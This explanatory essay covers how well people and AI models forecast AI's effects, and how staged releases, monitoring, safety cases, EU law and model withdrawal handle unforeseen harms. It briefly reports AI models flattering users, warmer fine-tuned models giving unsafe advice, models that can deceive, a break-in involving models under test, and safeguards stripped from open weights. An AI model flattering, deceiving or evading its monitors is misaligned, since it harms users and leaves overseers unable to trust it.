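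A comment beneath the institute's post makes the jump look smaller. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The experts still forecast progress that was too slow, since the question concerned the best published score, but the result doesn't show that AI made five years' progress in a few weeks.

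The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later survey in which the panel, for the first time, updated its answers to a question from summer 2025. Asking the same question again can show whether surprising outcomes change forecasters' minds.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may still overestimate how much it helps. The best-known test is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI. When allowed it, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of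 early 2025.

The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%. It lengthened the work by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The specialists in economics and machine learning whom METR asked for forecasts had been even more optimistic. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and adds the results of METR's later experiment.

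| Forecast or result | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning specialists | 62 |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured in early 2025 | 119 |
| Later experiment, returning programmers | 82 (range 62 to 109) |
| Later experiment, new programmers | 96 (range 85 to 109) |

Screen recordings suggest why the tools did not save time. With AI, the programmers spent less time coding and looking things up, but more time writing requests, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add. The tools might have saved time for beginners or for people working on unfamiliar code.

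METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and described it in February 2026. This time the estimates suggested that AI saved time, although both ranges still included no change. A new problem was that some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR concluded that programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were too weak to establish how much.

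The 19% slowdown therefore applies to programmers in early 2025 who were working on code they knew well. Anyone who cites it as the effect of AI on programmers today is probably wrong about both the direction and the size. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is harder to dismiss, because the later experiment did not retest it in the same way. Companies often ask staff how much time AI saves them, but in the one trial that could check such answers properly, the answers were wrong by 39 percentage points.

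The difficulty METR ran into also matters for other effects of AI. Once people refuse to work without a tool, researchers can no longer find out what it does by comparing work done with and without it.

### Radiologists and election deepfakes

Some well-known predictions about AI's effects were too dramatic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

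Almost ten years later, hospitals are short of radiologists. According to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

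His forecast treated a job as a single task. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Their other work included talking to patients and other doctors. If AI halved the time for interpretation and changed nothing else, the total work would fall by 18%. A 22% rise in the number of scans would then bring it back to its original level. Cheaper and faster scans could well produce such a rise, as could an ageing population.

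Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. A radiologist in the United States trains for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had cut training places in 2017, fewer new specialists would have qualified from 2022. The prediction may have had some effect anyway. In a survey of 484 British medical students published in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to choose radiology.

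Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic AI-generated recordings or pictures of real people) to deceive voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum's annual risk survey, published that January, ranked false information as the most severe global threat of the next two years and pointed to the coming elections. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

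The expected surge of AI-generated misinformation did not occur in the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in those elections, collected by the magazine WIRED. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services during major elections.

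This is good evidence against a flood of fakes, but weaker evidence that there was no danger. Fact-checkers can count only the fakes they find, and they can't see most private messages. The warnings may also have helped prevent a flood. American regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls soon after the New Hampshire case, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Nobody knows how many of those requests came from people who meant to deceive. Researchers can't tell whether the warnings were mistaken or helped prevent harm, because they have no comparable election in which nobody had warned or prepared.

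The warnings also focused on the risk that people would believe fakes. Legal scholars had pointed out years earlier that deepfakes would let politicians dismiss genuine recordings, an effect that counting deepfakes does not measure. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a real photograph of a crowd at Kamala Harris's rally was AI-generated.

### AI as a forecaster

If people underestimate how soon some changes will come and overestimate how dramatic others will be, a language model trained on far more text than any expert has read might forecast better. Results so far depend heavily on which questions are asked.

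Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test, CUSP, from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They gave six models questions about results that appeared after the models' training data ended. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the correct method from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time. No model exceeded 53% on these date questions, and answering "no" to all of them would have scored 57%.

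In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of opioid compound could strengthen pain relief without worsening side effects on breathing. Its answer was no, and its estimate when asked for a date was November 2029. The result had appeared by December 2025.

However, the yes-or-no questions may not test foresight well. GPT-5.4 did no better on results that appeared before its training data ended than on later ones, even though it might have read about the earlier results. Wu and colleagues made the false versions by altering real claims, so a model could fail by missing a small change in wording.

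The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of more than nine months for GPT-5.4. Part of this error arises because the test includes only advances published by March 2026. It omits similar projects that took longer or failed, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem too pessimistic about the advances that were included.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 30 models to forecast quantities that grow ever faster and may then suddenly stop growing, such as infections in an epidemic. For each quantity, a model gave a range of values, including one that it thought the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. More capable models made better forecasts over short periods but worse ones over long periods, where they recognised the growth but extended it too far.

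The pattern appeared in a computer game, simulated epidemics, American measles records from 1928 to 1962, and past data on COVID-19, house prices and extreme inflation. It did not appear when growth followed a straight line, even if a crash came afterwards. In one forecast of 1980s Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

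Ordinary yes-or-no scoring hides this mistake. Suppose two models both give a 60% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, and 500 occur. Each has a Brier score of 0.36. But one gave a 10% chance of more than 10,000 cases, and the other gave a 10% chance of more than a million. A standard penalty for an upper estimate that turns out too high is

penalty = 0.1 × (upper estimate − outcome)

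This gives 950 for the first model and 99,950 for the second. The difference would matter to a health department that ordered supplies for the upper estimate.

Telling the models what they were forecasting removed the problem for COVID-19 and reduced it for measles, but made no difference for extreme inflation. In the measles records, the more capable models gave higher estimates, which were closer to the real peaks in bad seasons but much too high in ordinary ones. Someone who fears being unprepared might reasonably prefer to overestimate. The models in the study were less capable than the best ones of late 2026, so the results don't show whether the newest models still make this mistake.

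AI forecasters do much better on ForecastBench, a test that uses real questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the difference between the best systems and the superforecasters is small enough to be due to chance. That doesn't prove they are equal, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions resolved so far mostly concern the near future and figures from existing data series. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because a program that predicts next week's commodity prices well may be no better than anyone else at predicting how AI will affect schools.

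Professional forecasters kept their lead over AI programs in tournaments run by Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the programs trailed by 11 points in the first of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and by 20 in the last, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap may not have grown. *FutureEval spring results* reports that ten professionals still beat the best programs on a set of 99 questions in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that such comparisons can understate AI's forecasting ability if they use ordinary models. Software built specially for forecasting seems to improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

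In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, a program from the company Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025, and an AI has since won one of the cups. A win is impressive, but luck helps decide any contest with few questions and many entrants. If 500 equally good forecasters entered and 50 of them were programs, a program would win about one cup in ten by chance.

Claims that AI already beats the best humans at forecasting often rest on tests in which researchers ask a model to predict outcomes that are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against relying on these tests because information about the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results.

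### Capability, adoption and consequence

Whether forecasters expect change too late or too soon seems to depend partly on what they are forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, they underestimated what AI would be able to do but overestimated the spread of green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. A model can pass a test as soon as it has the ability, whereas removing carbon on a large scale also requires factories, money and customers. Hinton's forecast went wrong in a similar way, since hospitals could buy programs that read scans and still need more radiologists. These are a few well-known cases from different fields, so they can suggest this pattern but not establish it.

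Experts also seem to find it hard to connect what AI will be able to do with how it will be used. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of work. A year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164. Asking the question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and nobody will be able to check them against outcomes for decades.

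Researchers have scored very few forecasts of AI's consequences, though these matter most for unforeseen effects. The institute says the AI questions it has checked from its 2022 tournament were about benchmarks and other signs of progress, not about AI's effects on its users. Its newer panel has forecast one possible consequence. The median expert expects beginners to make up 7.8% of new staff at 15 large technology companies in 2040, close to the current 7% and far below the 15% of 2019 and 2023. The institute will soon be able to check the panel's forecast for 2026, but a correct forecast would not show that AI was the cause, because interest rates or remote work could also keep the share of beginners low.

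An effect seen in one place may not appear in another. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, cites a hospital where deaths rose after it introduced a computer system for doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors. This children's hospital, in Pittsburgh, reported the rise in 2005. A children's hospital in Seattle introduced the same system and found no increase. A single forecast of the system's effect on deaths would have been wrong for at least one of the hospitals.

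METR could score its programmers' forecasts because it assigned AI to tasks at random, which gave it a comparison with work done without AI. Hardly anyone else has recorded a forecast of AI's effect on its users and then measured that effect with a randomized comparison. Many more people have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but Sarma and colleagues say that even on this question the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to use for calibration. A researcher would need about 170 independent forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time.

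## Acting before the effects are known

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about a new AI system before better forecasts are available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to gather and hard to interpret. A government that acts early may introduce a measure that proves useless or harmful and is hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur in the meantime, and some of it may be permanent.

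Waiting can do harm, as it did when manufacturers went on making CFCs for years after chemists had warned that they could damage the ozone layer. The harm from acting early is easier to overlook, but hospitals would have ended up short of radiologists if they had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training them.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected danger is real, *C* the cost of introducing a measure that proves needless, and *D* the extra harm from introducing a necessary measure late. On average, acting now costs (1 − *p*)·*C* and waiting costs *p*·*D*, so acting now is better when

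*p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*)

If *C* is 10 and *D* is 90, the government should act once it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. If it can easily repeal a mistaken measure, so that *C* is only 2, the threshold falls to about 2%. If *C* is still 10 but the harm is easy to reverse, so that *D* is only 10, the threshold rises to 50%. The government still has to estimate *p*, and interested parties will dispute the estimate.

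This calculation supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse. The advice applies to rules as well as machines, so a cautious legislature might give a new AI law an expiry date. But keeping a choice open costs money. A hospital that maintains its old procedures alongside an AI program pays for them every year, and its managers will be tempted to drop them if the program never fails.

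### Precaution, adaptation and a slower pace

The precautionary principle has a mild and a strict version. Governments adopted the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strict version requires the developer to prove that a product is safe before anyone may use it.

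The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because refusing a technology also has effects that nobody has proved safe. For example, a health service might delay AI-assisted colonoscopy until it had proof that doctors who use it lose no skill. Based on the results from American veterans, that service would miss adenomas in about 4,900 more patients per 100,000 colonoscopies. Many of those growths would be harmless, but the delay is not obviously the cautious choice.

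In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend adapting to AI's effects as they emerge. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology changes quickly. This would give people time to notice harms and respond, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of trouble. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

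Organisations can build resilience without forecasting the particular harm. An electricity company that keeps offline copies of its systems can recover from an attack whether or not AI helped the attackers. For lost skills, the *International AI Safety Report* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI.

However, adaptation works only if the first harms are small enough to learn from and the next ones come slowly enough for people to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for effects that depend on wide adoption and weaker for abilities that one group can use by itself. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), reports that new models abruptly increased the number of security flaws found in some critical software more than elevenfold. Defenders can use such models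 too, but they have to repair every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one. There is also little evidence yet that most proposed resilience measures work against harms from AI.

The newest of these positions is that companies should slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

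1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considers the letter premature because the models of the time could not deceive people or act as coherent agents. Amodei writes that studying the risks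 then was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

A slowdown would work only if nearly everyone who could build such models took part. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so his plan depends on governments that had shown little interest in it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the call but expected research to continue anyway, and that he suggested companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its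 models.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what the danger requires. He also thinks that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Slowing the frontier does least to address those effects. For example, pupils can copy their homework from models released years ago, and they will keep doing so whether the next model arrives in three months or two years.

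### What a staged release can detect

In a staged release, a company gives a system to successively larger groups of people and checks its effects before each step. The method resembles drug testing. A new drug usually goes first to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose, then to as many as several hundred patients, and then to 300 to 3,000. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it. The Singapore Consensus recommends similar trials of AI's effects on mental health, expanded cautiously and gradually.

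Tests before release are a poor substitute for such trials. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

A trial's size limits how rare a harm it can detect. If each user independently has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if a trial with *n* users finds no harm, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with that confidence, they need about 30,000 users, none of whom is harmed.

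The last column of the table applies each limit to a service with 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Users in the trial, none harmed | Highest rate still plausible | People affected at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 36 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

Researchers could therefore run a trial as large as a major drug trial and find nothing wrong with a program that goes on to harm a million people. AI companies have an advantage over drug companies because they can recruit three million users in an afternoon. A careful company could work through every row of this table before giving a new model to everyone.

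The calculation also assumes that someone recognises every case. If the company notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A trial has to measure the right thing too, and OpenAI's limited trial of the flattering GPT-4o update did not.

Many harms also happen without AI, so a trial will always find some cases and needs a comparison group. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new model raised that share to 0.165%, a company would need about 1.1 million people using the new model, and as many using the old one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among 1.2 billion users, the increase would represent 180,000 more people a week.

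### Effects that a larger trial would miss

Even a very large trial will miss effects that take longer to appear than the trial lasts. If a million people try a model for two weeks, they use it for about 38,000 years in total, but none of them uses it for longer than two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that there are few long-term studies of people who use chatbots heavily.

Other effects fall on people who never used the system. The Singapore Consensus cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. A trial that surveyed only an image generator's users would miss any of these children who had not used it, and the people who made the images might report being satisfied.

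Some effects also appear only when most people have the system. No examination board will change its rules because 1% of pupils have a new chatbot. If a harm arises when two companies' AI agents deal with each other, and a random 1% of companies have the agents, only one pair of companies in 10,000 can experience it, compared with every pair at full release. A developer can detect some of these effects by releasing a system to everyone in one town or industry instead of to a scattered 1%. This would show how local schools and employers respond, but not what happens to a national labour market.

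### Monitoring, incident reports and safety cases

Because trials miss so much, regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them, and AI companies can do the same with models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse or distress in conversations. But someone trying to avoid detection can open several accounts, and a researcher testing a model for flaws can look much like a criminal. Close monitoring also intrudes on other users' privacy.

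When monitoring or a complaint reveals harm, an incident report lets other companies and regulators know about it. The Singapore Consensus compares this with aviation, where rival aircraft manufacturers share accident data because a crash damages confidence in all of them. AI companies have a similar interest in sharing, but a company that openly reports a failure may lose customers to one that keeps quiet.

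A safety case is a structured argument, made before release and supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose a company wants to sell a diagnostic aid to hospitals. Its main claim might be that patients will be at least as safe as before. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the aid finds more disease, that doctors notice its mistakes, and that they can still work without it when it breaks down. For each claim, the company would set out its assumptions and whatever evidence it has. A reviewer could then see that the third claim has no evidence, even if dozens of trials support the first.

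Such a document would also be a dated record of what the developer expected, which studies of unforeseen effects usually lack. But it can address only the dangers its authors thought of, and they choose the evidence. Ball points out that Amodei concedes this about Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

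The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes how much is still missing:

- Research greatly neglects AI's downstream effects on society.
- Few outsiders audit how a company as a whole responds to warnings, although many failures come from the organisation and not the model.
- Methods for tracing models and AI-generated material exist, but companies use them far less than they could, and determined people can evade them.
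- Companies and countries still need a shared system for reporting incidents.

It also says that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face may be an example, since OpenAI already had monitoring programs it did not use.

### What European law requires

The European Union has made some of these practices compulsory. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the authorities without undue delay.

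These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI took nine days to discover that it was responsible, the five-day period would have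 started only after that discovery.

The Act deals better with sudden harms than with gradual ones. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. If a doctor whose skills have declined from relying on AI misses a cancer, the patient suffers serious harm, but neither of them would have reason to connect it with an AI program that was switched off at the time. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes actual harm and harm that is "reasonably foreseeable". A developer therefore has little duty to look for an effect that nobody has suggested, though it may have to act once the effect appears.

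### What withdrawal can undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually still control the model's behaviour after seeing its effects, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made its model flatter users. Withdrawing a model can still hurt people who have come to depend on it, as users' complaints about the replacement of GPT-4o suggest.

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights (its parameters). Anyone can download the weights, keep a copy and remove the safeguards by further training. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which stops casual users but not determined ones. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it, and a recall ordered by the Commission wouldn't remove copies from private computers. Publishing weights does let researchers examine the model and lets people adapt it to languages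 that large companies neglect. But it is the kind of decision Collingridge warned against, because a mistake is permanent.

Open models also limit control over closed ones. The Singapore Consensus estimates that the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a company withdraws a closed model because it has a dangerous ability, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability within a year. Theft of the closed model's weights could shorten that delay. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to resist the most capable attackers. Withdrawing a model also leaves in place any other models that developers trained on its output.

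Lost skills may be easier to recover for some people than for others. The Norwegian endoscopists' results suggest that experienced people may keep an ability or quickly recover it, but people who never learned it would still need to be taught. For example, banning chatbots in a school this year does not teach last year's pupils the mathematics they missed.

Institutions may be the hardest to change back, because many separate decisions depend on one another. METR found that some programmers already refuse to work without AI, so an employer that withdrew its AI tools might lose staff to one that kept them. A firm that stops hiring beginners for five years will later lack the experienced staff they would have become, even if it stops using the program that replaced them. It can recruit experienced people from elsewhere only if other firms kept training them.
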